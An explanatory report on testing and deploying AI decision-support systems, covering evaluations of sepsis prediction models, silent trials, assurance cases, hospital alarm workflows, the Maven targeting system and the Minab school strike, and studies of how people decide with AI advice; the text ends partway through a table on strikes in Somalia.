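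Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63, substantially below what Epic had reported. At an alert threshold of 6, it flagged 6,971 stays, and 843 of these, or about 12%, involved sepsis. Flagging the same number of stays at random would have caught about 460 cases. The model missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67% of the total. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received antibiotics in good time, and an alert could have helped these patients most.

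Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was about labels, because the two sides had tested how well the model predicted two different things. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it relied on billing codes to decide who had sepsis and when.

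The inputs were also a problem because they included antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the resulting alert may add nothing to what she already thinks. This isn't leakage, because the order is in the record when the model calculates its score. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much of the model's performance depended on such information. The University of Michigan reported in *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) that the model was no more accurate than a coin toss when it used only data from before septic patients received treatment or medical tests.

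Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, using a different type of model that hospitals can adjust with data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using it, and more than 100 still used the first version. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. To compare the four, they set the threshold for each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

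| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Threshold needed | AUROC | Specificity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 96% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one everywhere. It still ranked patients fairly well (AUROC 0.80 to 0.90) when the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis.

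But the thresholds differ so much that no hospital could safely have copied another's. With MetroHealth's threshold of 35, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the lowest rate of sepsis, yet a larger share of its flagged patients had it than at Michigan, because the model rarely flagged patients there who didn't have sepsis. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at finding sepsis that patients already have when they arrive at the emergency department than sepsis that begins in the hospital.

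These results may be somewhat too favourable. The alerts were live, so they may have prompted staff to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards the definition of sepsis, although sepsis rates didn't change noticeably. The researchers also excluded patients who developed sepsis within the first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using scores from that period. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The study didn't examine whether fewer patients died.

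Measured performance also depends on what testers count. Tuttle and colleagues tested the second version, without local adjustment, on 31,951 stays in three hospitals near Boston. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays, which makes this test similar to the invented second hospital. They first used the highest relevant score for each patient, which is the usual method, and found an AUROC of 0.86 and a positive predictive value of 14.5%. They then checked every hour whether the latest scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and only about 4% of alerts were right.

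A hospital that wants a daily watch list can count patients, but one whose nurses use each alarm to decide whom to examine next should count alarms. The running example allows each patient only one alarm, so its 30% looks better than the same system would to a nurse who gets repeated alarms. A hospital can mute repeats, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alarm, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that early false alarms had silenced later, correct ones. Their paper is a preprint, so other researchers may not yet have reviewed it.

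### Running the system where nobody can see it

Before the hospital shows anyone an alarm, it can hold a silent trial, running the system on live data while hiding its output from those who decide. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which infants would need surgery. In a test on a random fifth of the original data, its AUROC was 0.90.

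From August to December 2020, a research team recorded the model's predictions for new patients without showing them to the doctors. The AUROC was 0.50, and the model classified all 523 kidneys as needing surgery. The team first suspected a change in the patient group, which was younger than before and had a different balance of left and right kidneys. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

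Most of the trouble came from the image format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and the model was sensitive to differences between the two. When the team converted the new images to JPEGs first, the AUROC rose to 0.85.

The team had used the silent trial's data to find the repair, so that figure didn't come from an independent test. They retrained the model on the old and new data and ran a second silent trial with 711 kidneys. The AUROC was 0.91, with 97% sensitivity, but specificity was 54%, so the model still flagged nearly half of the kidneys that didn't need surgery. If the hospital had skipped the first trial, its doctors would have received a recommendation for surgery in every case.

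A silent trial also tests the model's connections to other systems. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models on live hospital records, lists broken data links among the faults such a trial can reveal, along with test groups that developers selected using information from after the prediction. In the hospital with the deterioration alarm, integrators could compare each stored score with the readings on the nurse's screen when the model produced it.

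The trial has to be long enough to show whether the system meets the required sensitivity of 75%. About 125 patients deteriorate in three months at the first hospital. If the system catches 100 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 87%, so it might fall short of the requirement. If it catches 400 of 500 over a full year, the range narrows to about 76% to 84%. The second hospital, with 200 such patients a year, would need two and a half years for the same precision.

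Hospitals have little official guidance on silent trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published trials and no formal guidelines. Nearly all the trials reported measures such as AUROC, but far fewer checked the output on the spot against what was happening to patients. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review from July 2026, describes the method as not yet standardised. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that an international project, CANAIRI, is developing guidance.

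A silent trial can't show how staff will respond to alarms, because nobody receives any. That takes tests of people working with the system.

### Three hundred tests without a failure

The hospital knows that its alarm will miss one deteriorating patient in five. Other failures, such as an alarm reaching the wrong phone, have to be much rarer. Suppose the integrators send 300 test alarms and all of them arrive correctly. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 successes would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. They can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. With 1,350 alarms a year, a 1% rate would still mean 13 or 14 failures.

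For *n* tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, so showing that no more than one alarm in 10,000 fails takes about 30,000 tests. If one test fails, the integrators would need about 470 tests, instead of 300, to support a limit of 1%.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred alarms sent to one phone on a quiet afternoon don't show what happens on other wards at night. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, add that testers need a reliable way to tell success from failure, and that the future has to resemble the past. An update to the phones would weaken the evidence from all the earlier tests.

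Testing alone cannot practically show that a system meets the safety standards of commercial aviation. Aircraft makers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight, and a billion hours of testing would take about 115,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers therefore also examine the design. If they have good reason to be 95% confident that it contains no faults, *n* hours without a failure make another 10*n* likely. Without that prior confidence, *n* hours without a failure give only about an even chance of another *n*.

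Engineers can assess the risk of rare failures in conventional software by examining how it works as well as by testing it. They can't examine a learned model in the same way, because its behaviour comes from fitting many examples and nobody understands its inner workings in enough detail. There is therefore little evidence about its rare failures beyond its own test results.

### Assurance cases and guards

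An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a main claim, breaks this down into smaller claims, and supports each of them with evidence. For the main claim that the deterioration alarm is safe enough for adults on the first hospital's general wards, part of the case might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
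|---|---|---|
| It catches at least 75% of deteriorating patients here | A year's silent trial | The label misses patients who stayed on the ward because intensive care was full |
| The inputs are available in time | Frozen copies of the record at the time of each score | The laboratory changes how it sends results |
| Someone who can act receives the alarm | Test alarms on every ward and every shift | Nobody carries the phone at night |

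The right-hand column matters most, and people who didn't build the system should help to fill it in. A test report can be correct and still leave out the phone. An assurance case at least gives reviewers a place to ask about it, though a polished diagram can also make a weak claim look well supported.

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) reports that software-related accidents in modern aircraft have come from requirements that failed to deal with a hazard, and none from software that failed to meet its specification. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers hadn't dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor. A hospital should therefore put at least as much effort into questioning the specification as into checking that the model satisfies it.

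Bloomfield and Rushby argue that if nobody can establish enough confidence in a model, the system should be checked while it is running. They would surround the model with simpler components, called guards, that engineers can understand and test thoroughly, so that the safety of the whole system depends less on the model. Other researchers try to make the model itself more reliable through training and testing. Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in that approach too, but don't think it can yet justify strong claims.

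In the hospital, a guard could be a fixed rule that raises an alarm whenever a patient's breathing rate passes a set limit, whatever the model's score. Suppose this rule catches 40 of the 100 patients whom the model misses each year and adds 300 false alarms. Sensitivity rises from 80% to 88%, and 26% of alarms are correct, just above the required 25%. A missed case counts as nine false alarms, so total harm falls from 1,850 units to 950 + 300 + 9 × 60 = 1,790. If the rule mostly caught patients whom the model had already found, it would add false alarms but find few extra patients.

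Guards work only if someone can specify which outputs are dangerous. That is possible for a breathing rate, and for a system that recommends how much current a power company should send through a line, because engineers know how much the line can carry. No simple rule can check whether a neighbouring country's army is about to attack. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge a further difficulty, which is that some guards need machine learning to identify the conditions around them, and these guards need their own evidence that they work.

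### When a component is a general-purpose language model

An organisation may build on a general-purpose language model, which can produce text for many tasks, rather than train a model for one task. The government committee's one-page intelligence summary could come from such a model. The supplier can't analyse the hazards of every use, because it doesn't know where customers will use the model. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that this work falls to those who build the application, here the integrators and any developers working with them. They also suggest, in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, that the questions in a hazard analysis should cover new kinds of error, such as lies and biased output.

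Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same messages can produce a different summary each time. Suppose the model leaves out the best evidence against an attack in one run out of ten. A single test has a 90% chance of missing this fault, but 20 runs on the same messages have an 88% chance of revealing it. Testers also need many sets of messages, because even 300 runs on one set test only one situation. Suppliers often offer a setting that reduces the randomness, but a slight change in the wording of a request may still change the answer.

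Old cases are also less useful as tests, because the model may have learned from them. If testers give it reports of troop movements from before a famous war, it may predict the war correctly because its training data included history books. Removing the names and dates may not help if the pattern of events is distinctive. This is another case of leakage, and testers can't check for it if the supplier won't disclose the training data. The safest test cases are unpublished and date from after the model's training ended, but a government will have few of those for decisions on war.

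The output is also harder to score, because a summary as a whole has no sensitivity or positive predictive value. Analysts could read a sample of the original messages, list the facts that matter, and count how many are missing from the summary and how many of its statements are made up. If summaries include probabilities, such as an attack being "90% likely", analysts should compare them with what later happened.

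If the specification requires a quotation for every claim, ordinary software can help catch invented facts by checking that the quoted words appear in the message. But it can't check whether the quotation supports the claim, or whether the summary leaves out a more important message.

Outsiders can still do some testing when a supplier withholds details about its model. The Michigan researchers could test Epic's model because they had its scores and the patients' records. But such a test applies only to the version tested, and a supplier that runs a language model on its own computers may replace it under the same name. Before testing starts, the integrator should get a contract that fixes the version and requires notice of any change. It should also keep a private set of test cases to rerun when it receives such notice.

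## How is the system fitted into an existing chain of decisions?

Hospital staff already have ways of noticing that a patient is getting worse. Nurses take readings, tell each other which patients worry them, and call doctors. Once the deterioration alarm has passed its silent trial, the integrator has to find out what these habits are and then fit the alarm in with them.

### Mapping the chain

Herrmann (2026) argues in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* that daily practice only partly follows management's rules. Staff develop conventions, which are habits they expect of each other because these solve coordination problems. The hospital's written procedures may tell a nurse to phone the doctor on call, while everyone on her ward knows to ask the senior nurse first. An alarm designed around the written procedures would bypass the senior nurse.

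The integrator can draw a better map by spending some nights on the wards and tracing ten or so recent cases back from the outcome, asking who knew what and when. The map should include times. Suppose patients become dangerously ill about two hours after their first abnormal reading. The nurse types in the reading after 40 minutes, the alarm takes another five, she reaches the patient 20 minutes later, and the doctor comes 45 minutes after that. This adds up to 110 minutes, which leaves ten for treatment. A faster model could save five minutes at most, but typing in readings at the bedside would save up to 40.

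Herrmann also points out that handing tasks to AI can create new ones. Somebody has to record what they found after each alarm, charge the phones, and notice if the alarms stop coming. If the map doesn't assign these jobs, they will probably fall to whoever is on the ward at night. The chapter draws on cases of predictive maintenance, where AI forecasts which machines need repair, so it supports the general point better than any particular arrangement for a hospital.

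### Data need an owner and two dates

For each data feed, the integrator should record who has to correct it and how old it may be. A record has two ages: the time since someone observed the fact, and the time since a computer last copied it. If a nurse weighed a patient in March and the system copied the figure this morning, the file looks new but the weight is months old. Integrators should therefore store both dates and set the limit on the date of observation. For the invented hospital, the list might begin like this:

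| Feed | Owner | Maximum age | If it is older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse and breathing rate | Nurse in charge of the ward | 4 hours | The screen shows "no current score" |
| Blood tests | Laboratory manager | 24 hours | The score carries a warning |
| Chronic illnesses | Admitting doctor | Current stay | The doctor confirms the list |
| Patient's ward and bed | Admissions office | 15 minutes | The alarm goes to a central desk |

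The last feed is easy to forget because the model doesn't use it to calculate a score. But without it, the alarm may go to a ward the patient has already left.

Staff also need a way to correct the data the system uses. If a nurse notices a wrong diagnosis and mentions it only in a free-text note, a model that reads the diagnosis list will keep using the wrong diagnosis. The integrator should test this by correcting a diagnosis in a dummy record and checking that the score changes.

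### Who gets the alarm, and how many can they answer?

The patient's own nurse is nearest but may be busy with another patient. A doctor can change the treatment at once but may be in the operating theatre. A single nurse who answers alarms from every ward gets plenty of practice, although she won't know the patients.

Suppose the hospital chooses the single nurse, who can spare two hours of each eight-hour shift. If each alarm takes her 20 minutes, she can answer six a shift. In practice, alarms repeat. If each of the 1,350 flagged patients sets off four, there would be 5,400 alarms a year, or about five a shift, which seems manageable.

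Even with that average, more than six alarms will come on about 23% of shifts if they arrive at random. To limit overloaded shifts to one in 20, the hospital would have to bring the average down to about 3.3. In practice it would have to be lower still, because nurses take readings in rounds and the alarms will come in clusters.

The integrator can reduce the nurse's load by muting repeat alarms, at the risk of silencing a correct one. The hospital can also pay for more nursing time, or raise the alarm threshold and miss more patients. If neither of them acts, the nurse will have to decide by herself which alarms to skip.

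### The right to disagree

The procedure should specify who may overrule the system, for low scores as well as alarms. The nurse may examine a patient, find him well and close the alarm with a one-line reason. She may also call a doctor about a patient with a low score, and the doctor must not use the score as a reason to stay away. Without this second rule, a doctor could use a low score to dismiss a nurse's concern. If the nurse and doctor disagree about an alarm, a named senior doctor decides.

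In training, nurses should learn which checks they must still do themselves. They need to know how often the system is wrong, and that it can't detect when someone has typed a reading into the wrong patient's record. They can practise on old cases, including some where the system was wrong, though practice may not be enough to prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

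### From one ward to the whole hospital

The hospital should widen the system's use in steps and fix a condition for each step in advance:

| Stage | Who receives alarms | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Nobody who treats patients | The system catches at least 75% of deteriorating patients, and at least 25% of alarms are correct |
| One ward, daytime | Its day nurses | Nurses reach nine in ten flagged patients within 30 minutes |
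| Same ward, day and night | All its nurses | The same result at night, with no lost alarms for three months |
| Four wards | The single responding nurse | No more than one overloaded shift in 20 |
| All general wards | The responding nurse, with extra hours | Regular checks continue |

A three-month pilot on one ward with a tenth of the hospital's patients will include only about 12 patients who deteriorate, which is too few to learn much about the model's accuracy. The pilot is useful for testing the phones, staffing and procedures. It should take place on an ordinary ward, because a ward with enthusiastic staff and nurses to spare may meet conditions that other wards can't.

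### What Duke changed around its model

*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how Duke University Hospital in North Carolina integrated Sepsis Watch, which predicts sepsis in emergency department patients, into routine care. In 2016 the health system's leaders brought together statisticians, data scientists, data engineers and clinicians, and the hospital began using Sepsis Watch in November 2018. Frontline staff helped design the model, the application and the workflow for using it.

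Nurses at Duke had mostly ignored alerts from an earlier warning score, so the new system's output goes to nurses on the rapid response team, who help with very ill patients across the hospital. One of these nurses watches a list of patients sorted by risk, reads the record of anyone at high risk, and phones the emergency doctor, who decides whether to treat the patient for sepsis. If the doctor starts treatment, the nurse tracks it and calls again if a step is overdue.

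The hospital had to give these nurses a new duty, train them, and agree with the emergency department on who was responsible for what. The nurses also had to make awkward phone calls, telling doctors on another team about the doctors' own patients. *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) describes how they learned when to call and what to look up first, so that doctors would take them seriously. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work", because the nurses were mending routines that the new technology had disrupted. If a hospital bought the same software but gave its nurses no time for this work, doctors could easily end up ignoring the calls.

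Duke made the system part of routine care, which Sendak and colleagues say is exceedingly rare for machine learning. But their paper describes a quality improvement project they worked on themselves, and it doesn't establish that the system saved lives.

### The Maven Smart System

Military targeting involves a longer chain and many more organisations. Palantir Technologies, an American data company, built the Maven Smart System under a $1.3 billion Pentagon contract, according to Military Times. Maven brings satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals into one program, where staff can view and rank possible targets and match them with weapons. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) adds that Maven runs on Gotham, Palantir's general data platform, and uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents.

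Accounts of Claude's role differ. Military Times reports that it ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. This claim is hard to reconcile with The New York Times (2026), which reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

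Palantir was the main developer, and the users included the staff of Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East. Several organisations shared the work of integrating the system. Former senior officers now employed by Palantir helped to keep the software running inside secure military networks, the Pentagon pushed for its adoption, and the Defense Intelligence Agency was responsible for the main target database. It is unclear who, if anyone, was responsible for the whole process from an intelligence record to a strike.

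### How an old record led to a school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The most detailed accounts come from Bloomberg, which spoke to officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The Los Angeles Times published Bloomberg's articles as *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (June 2026) and *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (September 2026).

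The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By about 2017, walls separated it from the base and it had its own entrances. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to MIDB, a database from the 1980s that the US military still treats as its authoritative record of targets and of places it must not strike. Others reviewed the building several times over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

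Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Before the war, staff entered the site into Maven under its old label, along with other possible targets, and Maven included it among those recommended for the first day. The site then went through further human review. *Minab School Strike*, The Free Press Journal's summary of the September investigation, reports that the people involved remained highly confident that it was a Guard facility.

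Several reviews protect well against mistakes only if the reviewers' errors are independent. Five reviewers who each had an independent 80% chance of noticing a mistake would all miss it about once in 3,000 cases. But if they all trusted the same wrong label, the fifth review would add almost nothing to the first.

The reports suggest several checks that could have broken this dependence:

| Check | What happened | Could it have caught the error? |
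|---|---|---|
| Updating the target database | The 2019 remark stayed in a separate tool | Yes, staff would have removed a known school from the list |
| Comparing old and new images | Targeting staff reportedly used images about seven years old; nobody has confirmed a comparison by software | Probably, because the new walls and entrances were visible |
| Searching public sources | The school had a website and appeared in business listings | Probably, and at little cost |
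| Target vetting, an optional review of the intelligence | Centcom vetted targets, but it is unclear whether it used this process | Probably, if reviewers looked at new images and earlier disagreements |
| Review by civilian-harm specialists | None took place; Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one | Unclear |

Newer images alone might not have been enough, since the playground was already visible in 2018. Albergotti explains that reviewers normally asked for a software comparison when they noticed something odd. A reviewer with no reason to doubt the label would probably not have asked for one.

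Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". People familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data. These staff were therefore relying on a check that Palantir said was not its responsibility. The specification and user training should both cover who checks for outdated records.

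### What is established about the strike

A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe that American forces hit the school and that the attack was a war crime (The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). It judged that the failure to update the intelligence and verify the target was more than negligence.

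The mission also reported that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials' accounts to Bloomberg don't include this. If it is correct, the old label may not have been the only reason for the strike.

The Pentagon had not released its own report by 23 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The United States hasn't publicly accepted responsibility, but NPR has confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the country responsible, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), an NPR interview. In May, Centcom's commander said the school was on an active missile base, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026). The UN mission found no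 evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

Several news organisations used their own sources to report that the intelligence was outdated. The Intercept (2026) did so on 11 March, and in July CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, 2026) described failures going back years. The details of how the site passed through Maven come mainly from unnamed officials cited by Bloomberg. Many later articles repeat Bloomberg's reporting, so their agreement adds little evidence.

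The military had classified the school's site years earlier, people entered it into Maven, and people approved the strike. But Maven did more than store a file, because the site came out of it as a recommended target for the first day. The reports don't establish whether a learned model, a fixed rule or an officer's own selection led to that recommendation, so they don't show that AI chose the school.

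The number of deaths is uncertain too. On 11 March The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175, and later that month Military Times reported at least 168. In early April Minab's prosecutor announced a final toll of 156, including 120 students (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). But in June Bloomberg put the total at nearly 200, and in July Cohen cited Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 adults. The figure 168 appears both as a total and as a count of children, so someone may have confused the two. In September the UN mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children. That is close to the prosecutor's count, but the mission may have relied partly on Iranian officials, so the two figures may not be independent.

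### Old records or too much speed?

Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, interviewed by Albergotti, blame the people who kept the records. They say analysts failed to recognise changes in satellite images and either missed public information about the school or left it out of the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since it can search far more material than people can. Officials quoted by The New York Times in March also thought human error more likely than a fault in new technology.

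The best evidence for this view is that reviewers had years before the war, with no deadline for an attack, and still didn't correct the record. A slower target review in February might have missed the mistake too.

In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation acknowledged to Bloomberg that the intelligence was outdated, but they also blamed the rush to prepare the opening attack, cuts in civilian protection staff, and overreliance on AI. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New Indian Express, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that staff had only days to assess and approve that many targets.

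Speed can increase the harm done before an error is found, even if it didn't cause the error. Suppose one record in 500 wrongly lists a civilian building as a military one. A force that strikes 50 targets a day would hit such a building about once in ten days, and could correct its procedures after the first mistake. A force that strikes 1,000 a day would hit about two in the first day, before anyone had investigated the first.

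The two explanations are largely compatible. A correct record would probably have kept the school off the list, and more time and staff would have given people a better chance of noticing that the record was wrong. The stronger claim that AI would have avoided the mistake is doubtful, because Maven contained AI and the site still passed through it. The software could have compared images or searched for a school website only if somebody had made those checks part of the process.

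A more accurate model might have made no difference at Minab. Military Times cites 2024 Pentagon figures in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. That is a serious weakness for finding a vehicle in a drone video, but at Minab the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, and the mistake was about what the building was. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports a similar judgement from former officials, who say the systems in the Iran war largely performed as programmed while people may have been unable to keep up. A model can meet its specification while the decision chain around it fails, so tests of the model alone would not have revealed the danger.

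After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. Someone still has to investigate each inconsistency. If the software flagged 200 of 1,000 targets and each took an analyst an hour to check, the analysts would need 200 hours in total, and a commander would have to decide whether to delay the attack.

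## Do people decide better with the system's advice?

An accurate model doesn't guarantee better decisions, so the hospital has to measure the decisions as well as the model. Even when alarms reach the right nurse in time, she may dismiss a correct one because the last two were false, or leave a sicker patient to respond to a wrong one. She may also have called the doctor already, in which case the alarm makes no difference.

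### The nurse, the system, or both together

A useful test compares how well people decide alone, how well they would do if they always followed the system, and how well they decide with its advice. Suppose nurses on their ordinary rounds would find 300 of the invented hospital's 500 deteriorating patients in time. The system flags 240 of those 300 and 160 of the 200 the nurses would have missed, for a total of 400.

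| How the nurses work | Patients found in time |
|---|---|
| Rounds, no alarms | 300 |
| No rounds, every alarm answered | 400 |
| Rounds, every alarm answered | 460 |
| Rounds, 40% of alarms ignored | 396 |
| No rounds, 40% of alarms ignored | 240 |

The model is the same in all four rows that include alarms, yet the results range from 240 to 460 patients. If the nurses trust the alarm enough to drop their rounds but are too busy to answer every alarm, the hospital does worse than it did without the system. If they keep their rounds and ignore 40% of alarms, they do much better than before, but slightly worse than if they had just followed every alarm. A full comparison would also count unnecessary trips to the bedside.

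*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest review of such comparisons, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely results are spread), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39.

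The losses came in tasks where people chose between options, which is what decision support is for. In tasks where people created something, such as a text, the combination tended to do better. People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, probably because people overruled it in the wrong cases.

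This doesn't mean that hospitals should remove the nurse. In many settings the law or common sense rules out letting the system act alone, so the practical choice is whether to give people its advice, and on average the advice helped. But that average covers very different tasks, many of them short laboratory exercises, and the experiments predate today's language models.

### Trials with language models

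Newer trials show the same gap. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults written accounts of medical problems and asked what the condition might be and where to seek help. Some could consult one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home. When given the accounts directly, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than the control group.

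Much of the loss happened in the conversation. People left out symptoms that mattered, and when a model listed several possibilities, they often didn't pick the right one. The participants were members of the public, so a doctor would probably describe the symptoms better. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The result is still a reason not to predict how well people will do with a model from how well it does on its own.

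Doctors can diagnose less accurately when some of the advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Doctors who received sound advice throughout scored about 85%, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored about 73%. The gap appeared even though all the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered checking its output. The trial had no group without advice, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

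### An assistant in Nairobi's clinics

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) tested a language model during real patient visits at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi that offer primary and urgent care around the clock. Penda's first decision-support tool used fixed decision trees, not AI, to remind clinicians what to do for some common conditions, but it couldn't handle the variety of cases they saw. Penda then tried an early language-model assistant. Care improved in some respects, but Penda concluded that the tool had to appear at the right moments without tiring clinicians with alerts.

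The next version, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o. At several points in a visit, it checks what the clinician has entered and gives a green, yellow or red signal, but the clinician still decides what to do. Green means it has found no concern, yellow offers advice that she may skip, and red requires her to read the comment before she continues.

The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compared clinicians who had AI Consult with clinicians who didn't. Independent doctors looked for errors in the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. If all of Penda's clinicians used it, it would prevent diagnostic errors in an estimated 22,000 visits a year, or about one in 18.

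This result depended on support for clinicians as well as the software. At first, clinicians with AI Consult ended 35 to 40% of visits with a red signal still showing, about the same share as in the comparison group, where the software ran unseen. Penda then had experienced colleagues coach them, tracked how each clinician used the tool, and recognised those who used it well. The share in the AI Consult group fell to about 20%. A hospital that measured only the first weeks might have decided that the assistant was useless.

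The red signals are a weak measure, since they show only that clinicians had satisfied the software. The doctors' ratings are better evidence, but they were based on written records. The assistant also prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the apparent improvement may come from the notes rather than from better decisions. OpenAI's own staff worked on the study. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say they felt better afterwards. Fewer errors should help patients, and Penda and the health organisation PATH set up a separate randomised trial to find out whether they do.

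### Following a machine that is wrong

Automation bias takes two forms. A nurse may act on a false alarm although the patient is plainly well, or she may trust the lack of an alarm and overlook a patient who looks grey and breathless. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Training that reduces one error can increase the other, so a hospital has to measure both.

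In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn studied both errors in a security task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After participants gave a first answer, some saw a suggestion, attributed to either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers also varied their description of how thoroughly the adviser had been tested.

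People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Whether people switched their answers also depended on how difficult the task was, how confident they were in their own answers and how the adviser was described.

The participants were ordinary citizens with nothing at stake, and officers who identify aircraft for a living may behave differently. The researchers also didn't train anyone in AI, so people who knew more about it may have differed in other ways. But the pattern suggests that an organisation that gives its staff a one-hour introduction to AI risks replacing their suspicion with too much trust. Herrmann describes the aim as calibrated trust, because too little trust wastes a useful tool and too much can harm people or equipment.

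### Somalia before and after Maven

Laboratory tasks can't show what happens to civilians when an army adopts such a system. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) tried to find out what happened in Somalia, using records from Airwars, which tracks civilian harm from military action. According to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, the US military introduced Project Maven's image recognition in December 2017 at an airbase in Somalia used by American special forces. Developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country.

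Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures for alleged American strikes:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

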